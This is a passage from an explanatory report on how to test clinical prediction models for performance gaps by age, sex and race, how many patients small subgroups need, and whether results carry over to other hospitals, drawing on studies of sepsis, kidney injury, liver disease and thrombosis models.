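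A coefficient of zero means only that performance does not steadily rise or fall with age, so performance could still be poor at both ends of the age range. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* found this pattern when it tested the pooled cohort equations, the US formulas for cardiovascular risk. Among White women in one dataset, the calibration slope was 0.58 at ages 40 to 49 and 0.47 at 70 to 79, but above 0.7 in between. Testers can find such a pattern by plotting a smooth curve of performance against age. Age bands are still useful for reporting results if testers choose them in advance.

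### Death from other causes

Some older patients die of something else before the predicted outcome can happen. Many models of long-term risk treat these patients as if they had left the study, so in effect they estimate risk in a world where nobody dies of any other cause.

Suppose that each year 2% of a group of 80-year-olds have a heart attack and 8% die of something else first. Over ten years, 13% of the group have a heart attack, but a model that ignores the other deaths predicts 18%. Among 50-year-olds with the same 2% rate of heart attacks but only 0.5% dying of other causes each year, the true figure is about 18%, so the model is accurate. A doctor who used the model to treat everyone with a risk above 15% would treat the older group even though their true risk is below that threshold.

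Testers who make the same mistake, treating people who died of other causes as having left the study, will also estimate a 10-year risk of 18% in the older group and conclude that the model is well calibrated. To find the error, they must count these people as not having had the outcome. Developers can correct the error by modelling the outcome and death from other causes together.

This mechanism may be part of why the pooled cohort equations tend to overestimate risk in the oldest group, but it cannot explain the similar overestimate at ages 40 to 49, when few people die.

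### Failures in the oldest patients and in children

The bowel-cancer models were well calibrated in patients under 50 but increasingly underestimated risk at older ages, which is a clearer fault than a low c-statistic. The error was greatest at ages 80 to 89, and larger in men than in women. A doctor who used one referral threshold for all patients would therefore refer older patients only at a higher real risk than younger ones.

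Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, report a much lower AUROC among older people. They trained a model on 15,685 participants in a US health survey, using eight predictors that need no blood test, and tested it on 1,285,783 people in a telephone survey. AUROC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39, 0.728 at 40 to 59 and 0.607 at 60 and over. The overall AUROC, 0.717, was lower than in either younger band, which can happen when the model ranks people within one band badly and that band contains many of the cases.

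Pall and colleagues call the gap severe bias. Age was the model's most important predictor, so AUROC should be lower within each age band than across all ages, but that alone would not make the oldest band so much worse than the other two. Pall and colleagues suggest that older people's illnesses are more complex and their survey answers less accurate. The outcome was also self-reported, so anyone with undiagnosed diabetes was counted as not having it. Checking calibration in the over-60s would show whether their predicted risks are wrong or the model only separates those with and without diabetes poorly. The paper's statistics also need some caution, because it reports no significant difference between men and women (p = 0.142) even though the 95% confidence intervals for their AUROCs, 0.721 to 0.725 and 0.710 to 0.714, do not overlap.

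AUROC is sometimes higher in older patients than in younger ones. In *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2026 study, the model's AUROC was 0.738 in people aged 60 and over and 0.677 in those under 45. It was much lower in people with obesity (0.592) than in overweight people (0.747). The model's predictors included body measurements, which may be less useful for telling people apart when they all have obesity, just as age is within an age band. The study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

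The age group a model serves worst can also depend on the measure. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that models had a much lower AUROC in older patients. Other networks had most often missed disease in the youngest patients in the same set of Boston images.

Children need separate tests because their normal values differ. A healthy newborn's pulse and breathing rate would be alarming in an adult, so a model trained on adults could rate a healthy baby as high risk. Risk can also change greatly over a few weeks of development. *How could artificial intelligence aid clinicians caring for preterm neonates* (Ketheeswaranathan, Fordington and Hartley, 2026) reports that attempts to take babies off a ventilator fail in 20% of those born at 28 to 31 weeks of pregnancy and in more than 60% of those born earlier. It warns that a model may do significantly worse at gestational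 ages with few babies in the training data. A single result for everyone under 18, or even for all newborns, would hide this weakness. A hospital that has not tested an adult model separately in children should use it only for adults.

### Kidney injury in women

In 2019, DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, DeepMind trained it on 703,782 US veterans, 93.6% of them male. The model had an AUROC of 0.921 and detected 55.8% of inpatient episodes. Its sensitivity was 56.0% for men and 44.8% for women.

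Lower sensitivity in women is weak evidence of a fault, because women have kidney injury less often. In a later sample of veterans, 6.0% of women and 10.7% of men developed it in hospital. Jie Cao and colleagues therefore examined the problem more closely, as the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes. They could not obtain DeepMind's model, so they built a similar one from decision trees, using records of about 223,000 veterans. They tested it on another 55,746 veterans and on University of Michigan patients, half of whom were women. They then trained it further on some of the Michigan patients, adding ten trees to the original 160.

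The table gives AUROCs for severe kidney injury (stage 3 or dialysis).

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, original model | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Michigan, after further training | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Veterans, after further training | 0.69 | 0.83 |

At Michigan, further training improved the model for both sexes and halved the gap between them. The half that was removed was a fault, because a better model was possible with the same predictors. Those predictors already included sex, so including it is not enough when the training data contain few women. The gap was confined to more serious cases. For kidney injury of any severity, the original model performed as well in Michigan's women as in its men.

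The gap among veterans is harder to explain. Cao and colleagues selected a sample of Michigan women who were similar on average to the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.86 in this sample, compared with 0.69 in female veterans. They concluded that differences in care at the veterans' hospitals were more likely to explain the gap than patient characteristics or a shortage of women in the training data. However, matching on four averages leaves many other differences between the patients.

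The figures for female veterans are also very uncertain. Only 94 women in the whole sample developed severe kidney injury, so the test set probably contained about 19 of them. The published 95% confidence interval for the original model, 0.65 to 0.77, is too narrow because it was calculated as if repeated predictions for the same woman were independent. The fall from 0.71 to 0.69 after retraining is too small to show that retraining made the model worse for female veterans.

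### Missed liver disease in women

In a 2022 study, researchers rebuilt published models that detect liver disease from blood tests. The original developers had all used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which has 441 men and 142 women, and had not checked performance by sex. The researchers trained four types of model on 100 random splits of the data. Overall accuracy was 71% to 79%, in line with the published results. All four types missed disease more often in women than in men, by 3 to 24 percentage points. The gap was above 20 points for the two types that earlier papers had rated most highly.

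Men had more false positives. As with the X-ray models, this combination could come from a threshold that suits one sex better. But three of the four types also had a lower AUROC in women, by 3 to 7 points, which changing the threshold could not correct. Some blood markers may be less informative in women. In this dataset, albumin was more closely related to disease in men, and two liver enzymes were more closely related to it in women.

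The researchers then balanced the sexes in the training data by generating artificial records, and selected the five most useful predictors. The models were now 5 to 7 points more accurate in women than in men, but the rate of missed disease was still 10 to 23 points higher in women. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the models favoured women.

These results rest on few patients. Each split left about 175 people for testing, roughly 43 of them women, and repeating the split 100 times added no patients. The statistical tests treated the 100 runs as independent, so they overstate how certain the gaps are.

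### Separate models for men and women

If predictors work differently in women, a developer could train a separate model for each sex. Markus tested this on Dutch primary-care records in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*. The models predicted hospital readmission within 30 days in 44,938 patients and dementia within five years in 30,985 people aged 55 to 84. Separate models brought no consistent improvement. They changed AUROC by between −0.022 and +0.004 and widened the gaps in error rates, especially for dementia. Each model learns from only about half of the patients, which may cancel out any advantage.

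The shared models had similar AUROCs for men and women but different error rates. For readmission, women had a lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate, as expected from their lower readmission rate (9.8%, versus 12.2% for men). For dementia, both were higher in women, although slightly fewer women developed it. Markus concludes that AUROC and calibration are not enough to assess fairness. The only evidence on calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. Two groups can have the same Brier score even if the model overestimates risk in one of them. A calibration curve for each sex would show whether the dementia model overestimates women's risk, though imprecisely, because the test set had only about 90 dementia cases of each sex.

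### Age, sex and race as inputs

Most of the models above use age and sex as predictors. Whether a model should also use race is much more controversial.

The argument for including a demographic variable such as race is that it makes predictions more accurate. If two groups have different risks at the same values of the other predictors, a model that ignores the group will be wrong for at least one of them, usually the smaller, because the larger group has more influence on the average. Ladin and colleagues illustrate this with data on more than a million Americans with prediabetes. Black patients had a roughly 35% higher risk of diabetes than White patients, and a model without race underestimated Black patients' risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places using the model without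 race and 51% using a model with race.

Ladin and colleagues also give arguments against including race in a model. Doing so conflicts with the principle that people should not be treated differently because of their race. It may encourage the false belief that racial groups are biologically distinct, when race is a social category that stands in for causes such as poverty, environment and the effects of racism. It may also reduce patients' trust in their doctors, although Ladin and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this. Including race can also increase bias when the outcome being predicted is itself biased. A model that predicts cost in place of health need would use race to predict Black patients' lower spending more accurately, and would underestimate their need even further.

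GUIDE is a set of 31 items on when a clinical prediction model may use race. A panel of 14 experts, including clinicians, statisticians, lawyers and ethicists, voted on the items over five meetings, and at least 75% had to agree on each. The panel declined to recommend removing race from every model. When a decision balances benefit and harm for one patient, the panel accepts race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information that staff could collect, and large enough to change some patients' treatment. When a model is used to ration something scarce, the panel wants the choice to include race to depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities. The panel also says that doctors should tell patients when a model uses their race.

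Even a clear gain in accuracy from including race may not meet the panel's last condition for individual decisions. Treatment changes only for patients whose predicted risk crosses the treatment threshold, so the clinical benefit can be modest. Ladin and colleagues accept that a model without race may be preferable in that case.

Several widely used formulas no longer include race. Older equations for kidney function gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a White patient with the same blood creatinine, which could lower the Black patient's priority for a transplant. The PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk also leave out race, which the older pooled cohort equations used. Ladin and colleagues object that developers who removed race from formulas did not always report the new version's calibration in each racial group. Overall performance can stay the same while the predicted risks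 for a small group become badly wrong. The comparison of PREVENT across ethnic groups described earlier measured ranking, so it does not settle this objection.

The panel's conditions for individual decisions are also a reasonable test for age and sex, which will usually meet them. Rationing is harder to judge, because a programme that selects people by their risk of disease favours the old, while one that selects by years of life gained favours the young.

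### Evidence that a difference is legitimate

A difference between groups is legitimate if it would remain in the best model anyone could build and if using the model still helps each group. The first thing to check is calibration, with a curve for each sex and across the range of ages. The bowel-cancer models are poorly calibrated in the oldest patients, whatever the reason for their low c-statistics. The check is reliable only if outcomes are recorded accurately, and for long-term risks it must account for deaths from other causes.

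Next, developers can try to improve the model for the group it serves less well. Retraining at Michigan narrowed the gap between women and men, so much of that gap was not legitimate. Adding predictors can also narrow a gap. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* found that age and sex alone gave a c-statistic of about 0.80 in people aged 18 to 69, but ranked older people much less well than models with more predictors. In one test on older women, an existing risk score had a c-statistic of 0.70 and a fuller model had 0.78, so at least part of the existing score's weakness in this group was avoidable. If retraining, separate models and new predictors all fail to narrow a gap, the disease is more likely to be the cause, although a useful predictor may still be missing.

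Testing at other hospitals helps to show whether a difference comes from biology or from care. A difference caused by biology should appear wherever similar patients get similar care. If the difference varies widely between hospitals, as the gap in severe kidney injury did, testers should look at how staff treat patients and record their illnesses.

Even a legitimate difference by age or sex leaves patients undetected. A hospital could respond without changing the model, for example by offering another test to younger patients who have worrying symptoms but a predicted risk below the threshold.

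## Whether small groups can be tested reliably

Several of the gaps described so far were measured in very few patients. The test of the kidney-injury model on female veterans probably included about 19 women with severe injury, and each test of the liver-disease models had roughly 43 women. In groups this small, a gap can appear by chance, and a real one can go unnoticed.

### How many cases a group needs

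The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the group have the outcome, not on how many patients there are. If *n* patients have the outcome and the model flags a share *p* of them, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The younger patients in the running example include 50 cases, and the model's sensitivity for them is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 369 cases, or roughly 7,400 patients at a prevalence of 5%.

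A gap between groups is less certain than either group's own figure, because the errors in both contribute to it. The 20-point gap in the running example has an interval from 5 to 35 points. The hospital can be fairly confident that the model misses a larger share of younger patients, but it can't tell whether the difference is small or very large.

Real subgroups are often small. In the four-site study of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had only 32 encounters at Michigan in which an Asian patient developed sepsis. If the model's sensitivity in this group were 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% to 77%. A comparison with the 1,078 sepsis encounters among White patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity only if it were about 25 percentage points. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, because 1,097 encounters of Asian patients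 did not involve sepsis. An estimated rate of 17% would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

Estimating calibration usually takes more data than estimating sensitivity. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from 0 to about 30%.

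One recommendation is to replace the rule of thumb of 100 or 200 cases with formulas. The tester enters the expected prevalence, AUROC, calibration and spread of predicted risks, and chooses how wide an interval to accept for each performance measure. The formulas then give a sample size for each measure, and the largest is the minimum for the study. A covid-19 model needed 347 patients for AUROC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, and 949 (408 of them with the outcome) for the calibration slope.

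The calculated sample size is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If patients' predicted risks are closer together than expected, as is likely within a narrow age band, estimating the calibration slope requires more than 949 patients. To get the same precision in a subgroup, testers must calculate the sample size from that subgroup's figures and find that many patients in it. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) extends the formulas so that testers can enter a range of plausible values instead of a single guess, and set a target precision for minority subgroups.

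Not every estimate has to be precise. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, which concerns the data needed to build a model, uses the example of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. For a model built on 453 patients, people with the rarest combination of predictors have a true risk of 49% and a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. But doctors would start preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%, so the wide interval would not change anyone's care. A tester with limited data can concentrate on whether a group's predicted risks are accurate near the treatment threshold.

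### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A significance test starts from the assumption that two groups do not differ and rejects it only if the data strongly contradict it, which small samples rarely do. In simulations for *KAISEN*, a paper on auditing clinical risk models, a test detected a true 5-point gap 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, 45% with 4,000, and 73% with 8,000.

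Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis*, treated a non-significant result as evidence of fairness. Their model predicts which patients with a clot in the veins of the brain will have a poor outcome after three months. They checked whether the relation between predicted risk and outcome changed with age, sex or treatment. They found no statistically significant change and concluded that the model's performance was "consistent and unbiased" across groups, although they describe the analysis as exploratory in their abstract.

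The external test had 152 patients, of whom 46 had a poor outcome. Sensitivity was 75% for men and 73% for women. If poor outcomes were equally common in both sexes, these figures come from about 28 men and 18 women with poor outcomes. The true sensitivity for women could then be anywhere from 28 points lower than for men to 24 points higher. The published interval for women, 65% to 81%, is too narrow, because it would require about 118 women with a poor outcome, and the whole test had only 46 such patients of either sex.

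*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* is more cautious about small groups. The model was right about all four patients aged 40 and over, but the researchers declined to draw any conclusion about fairness from so few. Figures from small groups can also be odd. Only two of the 22 patients under 16 failed to respond to treatment, and the model ranked both above all the others (an AUROC of 1) but flagged neither (a sensitivity of zero).

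Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that a significance test on a large administrative dataset will detect any gap, even one too small to matter.

### Testing against a tolerable gap

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The tester first states the largest gap the hospital would tolerate, then assumes that the real gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose this for clinical models in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

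In the running example, the 90% interval for the gap in sensitivity is 8 to 32 points. If the hospital tolerates a gap of 5 points, the gap is too large, because the whole interval lies above 5. If it tolerates 10, the result is inconclusive, because 10 falls inside the interval. The thrombosis model could not pass a comparison of men and women at any tolerance below about 24 points.

Watson and colleagues calculate how many patients a test needs to have an 80% chance of passing a model that truly performs equally well in both groups. They assume that a quarter of patients belong to the disadvantaged group and that sensitivity is 75%. The test then needs about 1,200 patients at a prevalence of 25%, 3,100 at 10% and 30,700 at 1%. These figures depend on the "four fifths" tolerance described earlier, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, which would let sensitivity drop from 75% to 60%. Watson and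 colleagues use it only to allow comparison with other research. Applying the same ratio to the share of patients missed raises the 1,200 to 11,100.

A dataset can be large enough to test some performance measures but too small for others. Watson and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a gene mutation in patients with lung cancer, using a dataset of 1,465 patients, 6.1% of them of Asian ancestry. A test could probably confirm that positive predictive values are similar across groups, because they are close to 100% and so vary little by chance. It probably couldn't confirm that sensitivity is similar, because only about 22 of the Asian patients would have the mutation.

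At Michigan, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the sepsis model could not pass for Asian patients even if its measured sensitivity were the same for them as for White patients, because the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 14 points either way. If a hospital rejected every model that failed for this reason, it would have few left, and patients in small groups might lose a useful one. But accepting every model without a statistically significant gap would reward developers for testing on few patients.

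It is better to report an inconclusive result as inconclusive. For this reason, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software used in approving insurance coverage for treatment, compares the width of each interval with the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, which requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, from screening, which aims to miss as few violations as possible and accepts more false alarms. A hospital deciding where to look more closely before deployment needs screening.

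### Testing many groups at once

If a hospital tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level and the model treats all of them equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. It works however the tests are related, but makes real gaps much harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which the KAISEN team used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, and assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the patients to estimate how closely results for overlapping groups are related. It is less strict when groups share many patients, but resampling is unreliable in very small groups.

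Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, applied the Romano–Wolf method to 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients. The study compared two models that predict death in hospital to find the subgroups where their AUROCs differed most, giving more weight to subgroups with high mortality. It measured disagreement between models, not unfairness between groups, but the statistical problem is the same. Although the test set had 50,650 admissions, the difference in AUROC could be distinguished from a preset minimum in only nine subgroups. Only one of these, patients with a heart diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable result. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest score, but there were too few of them to confirm it. In simulations, the method also detected differences too often in very small groups.

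Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator accusing a developer of bias should correct, because testing enough groups will eventually produce a false accusation. A hospital screening for danger may prefer to investigate a few false alarms than miss a real problem. A hospital that approves a model only if every group passes an equivalence test needs no correction, since each added group makes approval harder.

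### What happened when researchers stress-tested an audit

The KAISEN team built an audit and tried to make each part of it fail. They used synthetic records, so they knew which disparities were real. The records covered 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients per disease. The team compared groups by 15 characteristics, including race, sex, age, income and insurance.

The size of a gap did not reliably predict whether it would be significant. Across the 15 characteristics, the rank correlation between the average gap in error rates and the number of diseases with a significant gap was 0.56. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect for that characteristic raised the correlation to 0.78. Some of this increase is expected, because a significance test also compares a gap with its uncertainty. Still, the average gap and the number of diseases with a significant gap can each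 mislead when read alone. The gap by race averaged 0.27 and was significant in 11 diseases, while the gap by food security averaged only 0.19 but was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the outcome, compared with 123 in the smallest food-security group. The gap by age averaged 0.11 and was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only age gaps above 0.33.

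The team recommends reporting every result with the number of cases in the smallest group and the detectable gap. The detectable gap is a rough guide, since several smaller gaps were still significant in all 16 diseases.

Another part of the audit was meant to find the cause of a gap. It altered the features thought to act as proxies for group membership, measured how much the predictions changed, and compared this with a measure of errors in the recorded outcomes. With the right proxies and a single cause, it was correct in all 144 cases. When the team gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it never identified the model as the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and attributed the gap to errors in the recorded outcomes in the other 12, with no warning that anything was wrong. When both causes were present, it identified only one.

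These results come from synthetic data, so they give no estimate of how often real audits fail. They do show that a test can find no bias because the model is fair, because the groups were too small, or because the testers examined the wrong features. Testers should choose and justify the proxies before running the test, and publish the list with the result.

### Borrowing strength from other hospitals and groups

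The pooled testing described earlier can narrow these intervals. The four sites in the sepsis study had 198 encounters of Asian patients with sepsis. At a sensitivity of 60%, pooling them narrows the interval from 43%–77% at Michigan alone to 53%–67%. If a model were equally sensitive in Asian and White patients, an equivalence test with a 10-point tolerance would have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing it. Pooling assumes that the sites define the outcome and the groups in the same way, and the result is an average that may not hold at any one hospital.

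A hospital can also borrow strength from its other groups by moving each group's result towards the overall average, a method called shrinkage. The adjusted estimate is

*w* × (group's result) + (1 − *w*) × (overall result), with *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the typical difference between groups' true results and σ is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose sensitivity is 60% overall and 40% in a group with 32 cases, and true sensitivities typically differ by 5 points. The standard error is about 8.7 points, so *w* is 0.25 and the adjusted estimate is 55%. With 1,000 cases, *w* would be about 0.9 and the estimate would hardly move.

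Shrinkage reduces the average error across many groups, and Adu Bonsu used it as a secondary analysis to stabilise results for small subgroups. It assumes that the groups resemble one another, which is what is in doubt. If the model really detects only 40% of cases in the small group, shrinkage removes three-quarters of the gap from the adjusted figure. Testers should also report the unadjusted result and its interval.

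### Intersectional groups and automated search

A model can perform equally for men and women, and for Black and White patients, but still fail for particular combinations of sex and race. In this invented example, each of the four combinations has the same number of cases.

| Sensitivity | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Black | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

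Tests by sex and by race would find no gap, although sensitivity differs by 40 points between Black men and Black women.

Intersectional groups can also have too few patients to test reliably. The largest average gap in KAISEN, 0.70, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. There were 14 such groups, and the smallest had about three patients with the outcome, so its sensitivity was essentially limited to 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The team had not planned a significance test for these groups and did not present the gap as a finding.

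Software can search for failing groups instead of relying on a list, for example by fitting a decision tree to the model's errors. The number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 groups, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each one. The worst result in a search exaggerates the problem because it partly reflects bad luck. Among 100 separate groups with 50 cases each and a true sensitivity of 60%, the lowest measured sensitivity would typically be about 43%. Testers should search in one half of the data and measure the suspected group again in the other half. This works only if the recorded characteristics can describe the failing group and the second half contains enough of its patients.

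Multicalibration combines a search with a repair. It requires that, for every group *g* on a list and every band *b* of predicted risk,

|E[*Y* − *R* | *G* = *g*, *R* in *b*]| ≤ α,

where *Y* is the outcome, *R* the predicted risk and α a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, so the list can include women, Black patients and Black women. An algorithm looks for a group and band where the average prediction is wrong by more than α, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats until it finds none. Each shift brings the predictions closer to the outcomes in the data used, so the repair need not reduce overall accuracy.

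Multicalibration assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that each combination of group and risk band contains enough patients. For patients with a risk of about 10%, estimating the average error to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,500 patients in that combination. With fewer, the algorithm may correct errors that arose by chance and create new ones. In KAISEN, a simpler method that recalibrates each group separately improved average calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Multicalibration does not aim to equalise error rates either.

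### Which groups to test

Each added group reduces precision or produces false alarms, so testers need reasons for the groups they choose. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Only 19% used socioeconomic groups, such as type of insurance, and 14% used clinical groups. None examined disability or limited English.

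The team also asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care which groups three predictive tools might harm. The respondents named 11. One clinician worried that a tool for avoiding unnecessary blood tests might make errors for patients on dialysis, because their results fluctuate. A developer of a tool that reads heart tracings said that a pattern suggesting disease in other patients can be normal in young Black athletes. For a readmission model, a clinician and patients mentioned people with limited English, who may struggle to follow discharge instructions. These are concerns from one health system, not measured failures, but each gives a reason to expect a problem. A hospital could choose a short list of such groups before testing and treat results for any other group as exploratory.

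Testing a model on any of these groups requires knowing which patients belong to it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, race was unknown for 124 encounters with sepsis, compared with 30 recorded for Asian patients. Leaving out the unknowns assumes that the model performs equally well whether or not a patient's race is recorded. If a quarter of the 124 were Asian, the group would roughly double in size and its result could change substantially.

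Some researchers estimate missing race from other information, such as census data. This puts some patients in the wrong group, which tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. If 20% of the patients assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12, assuming the mistakes are unrelated to how well the model performs. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals add standard fields for missing information such as preferred language, use of an interpreter and housing.

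### What would settle the question

Michigan took four months to record its 32 encounters with Asian patients who had sepsis. At that rate, it would need almost four years to collect the 369 required to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. Eight health systems, each with as many cases as the average site in the study, would together have enough already. Testers would need about 820 cases, or 17 such systems, to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is within 5 points of a much larger group's. Epic reported that 95 organisations were using version 2 in August 2025, so the data probably exist.

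As in the four-site study, the organisations would not have to share patient records. Each could publish, for every group, how many patients had sepsis, how many did not, and how many of each the model flagged at the local threshold. They would also have to publish separate counts for intersectional groups, because the result for Asian women can't be worked out from one table by race and another by sex. Broad categories would also hide the results for the groups within them. At MetroHealth, the category "other" combined American Indian, Middle Eastern, multiracial and several other groups, and included only seven encounters with sepsis.

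## Whether results carry over to another hospital's patients

Even a precise result for a small group describes only the hospitals that supplied the patients. The first Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, and gaps between subgroups may vary as widely. A hospital considering a model that passed tests elsewhere needs to know how its patients differ from those tested, and whether the difference affects the model's performance.

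### Comparing two hospitals' patients

Testers can start with a table comparing the two hospitals' patients by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnoses, laboratory values and prevalence of the outcome. The table shows which characteristics differ, but it is hard to judge overall similarity from it. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. One test sample had predictor values close to those of the training patients, but fewer of its patients had clots (16%, compared with 22%). Another had almost the same share of patients with clots (23%), but its predictor values differed. The averages alone do not show which sample is more like the training population.

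A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both hospitals' patients came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the value of a predictor at which the hospitals' cumulative shares of patients differ most. If 50% of one hospital's patients and 80% of another's are under 65, the gap at that age is 30 percentage points. Testers can repeat the test for each predictor, correcting for the number of tests.

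Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting a shift in images, which have too many pixels to test one by one. They altered test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing some categories, and counted how often each method detected the change. One method trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The best method overall ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the original model's predicted probabilities.

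| New images available | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts detected from the model's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Shifts detected by a classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's probabilities detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones. The images showed handwritten digits and everyday objects, so the rates may differ for patient records. The best-performing method still suits hospitals because it needs only the predicted risks at each site, not the vendor's formula.

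None of these tests uses outcomes, so a hospital can run them within days of connecting a model to its records. For the same reason, they cannot detect concept shift, in which similar patients have different risks at the two hospitals.

### The membership model

A membership model summarizes the difference between two hospitals' patients in a single figure. Testers pool the hospitals' records and train the model to predict which hospital each patient came from. The closer its AUROC is to 0.5, the more alike the two hospitals' patients are. If half of one hospital's patients and 80% of the other's are under 65, a membership model that uses only whether a patient is under 65 has an AUROC of 0.65.

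Debray and colleagues include the outcome as well as the predictors, so their version needs outcome data from both places. They applied it to the clot model, using three test samples.

| | Training sample | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
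| AUROC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Actual odds of a clot divided by predicted odds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

A hospital that relied only on similarity to the training patients would have misjudged how well the clot model carried over. The model ranked patients best in the two samples that least resembled the training patients, where predicted risks were more spread out and ranking was therefore easier. In the most similar sample, the AUROC was slightly lower than in training and the predicted risks were clearly too high.

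Debray and colleagues use the membership model to interpret a completed test. Good performance on different patients is better evidence that the prediction model will work elsewhere than good performance on very similar patients, which shows only that the original result is reproducible. The method needs individual records from both places, which a vendor may not release, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the prediction model's score.

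### Why a detected shift may do no harm

A shift leaves a model's performance unchanged if it involves a characteristic unrelated to the model's errors, or if the model handles the new patients equally well. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their methods detected the shift, but the network's accuracy did not fall. With enough data, a test will also detect shifts far too small to matter. They found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right, and that difference was harmless too.

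In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data on 11,931 patients with bleeding around the brain, drawn from 14 trials and hospital registries. They built a model of recovery on 13 of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 14. The recovery model's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The AUROC of the membership model, which distinguishes patients in one dataset from those in the rest, ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. The two AUROCs were almost uncorrelated across the 14 datasets (about 0.04). In the most distinctive dataset, the recovery model's AUROC was 0.75, close to its average of 0.74.

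The lowest AUROC, 0.52, came from a trial that had not recorded two of the six predictors, so the researchers had to estimate them. de Winkel and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to case mix, but their own results suggest that the model ranked the patients badly even though they varied enough to be ranked well. Its AUROC in that trial would have been 0.78 if its predicted risks had been correct.

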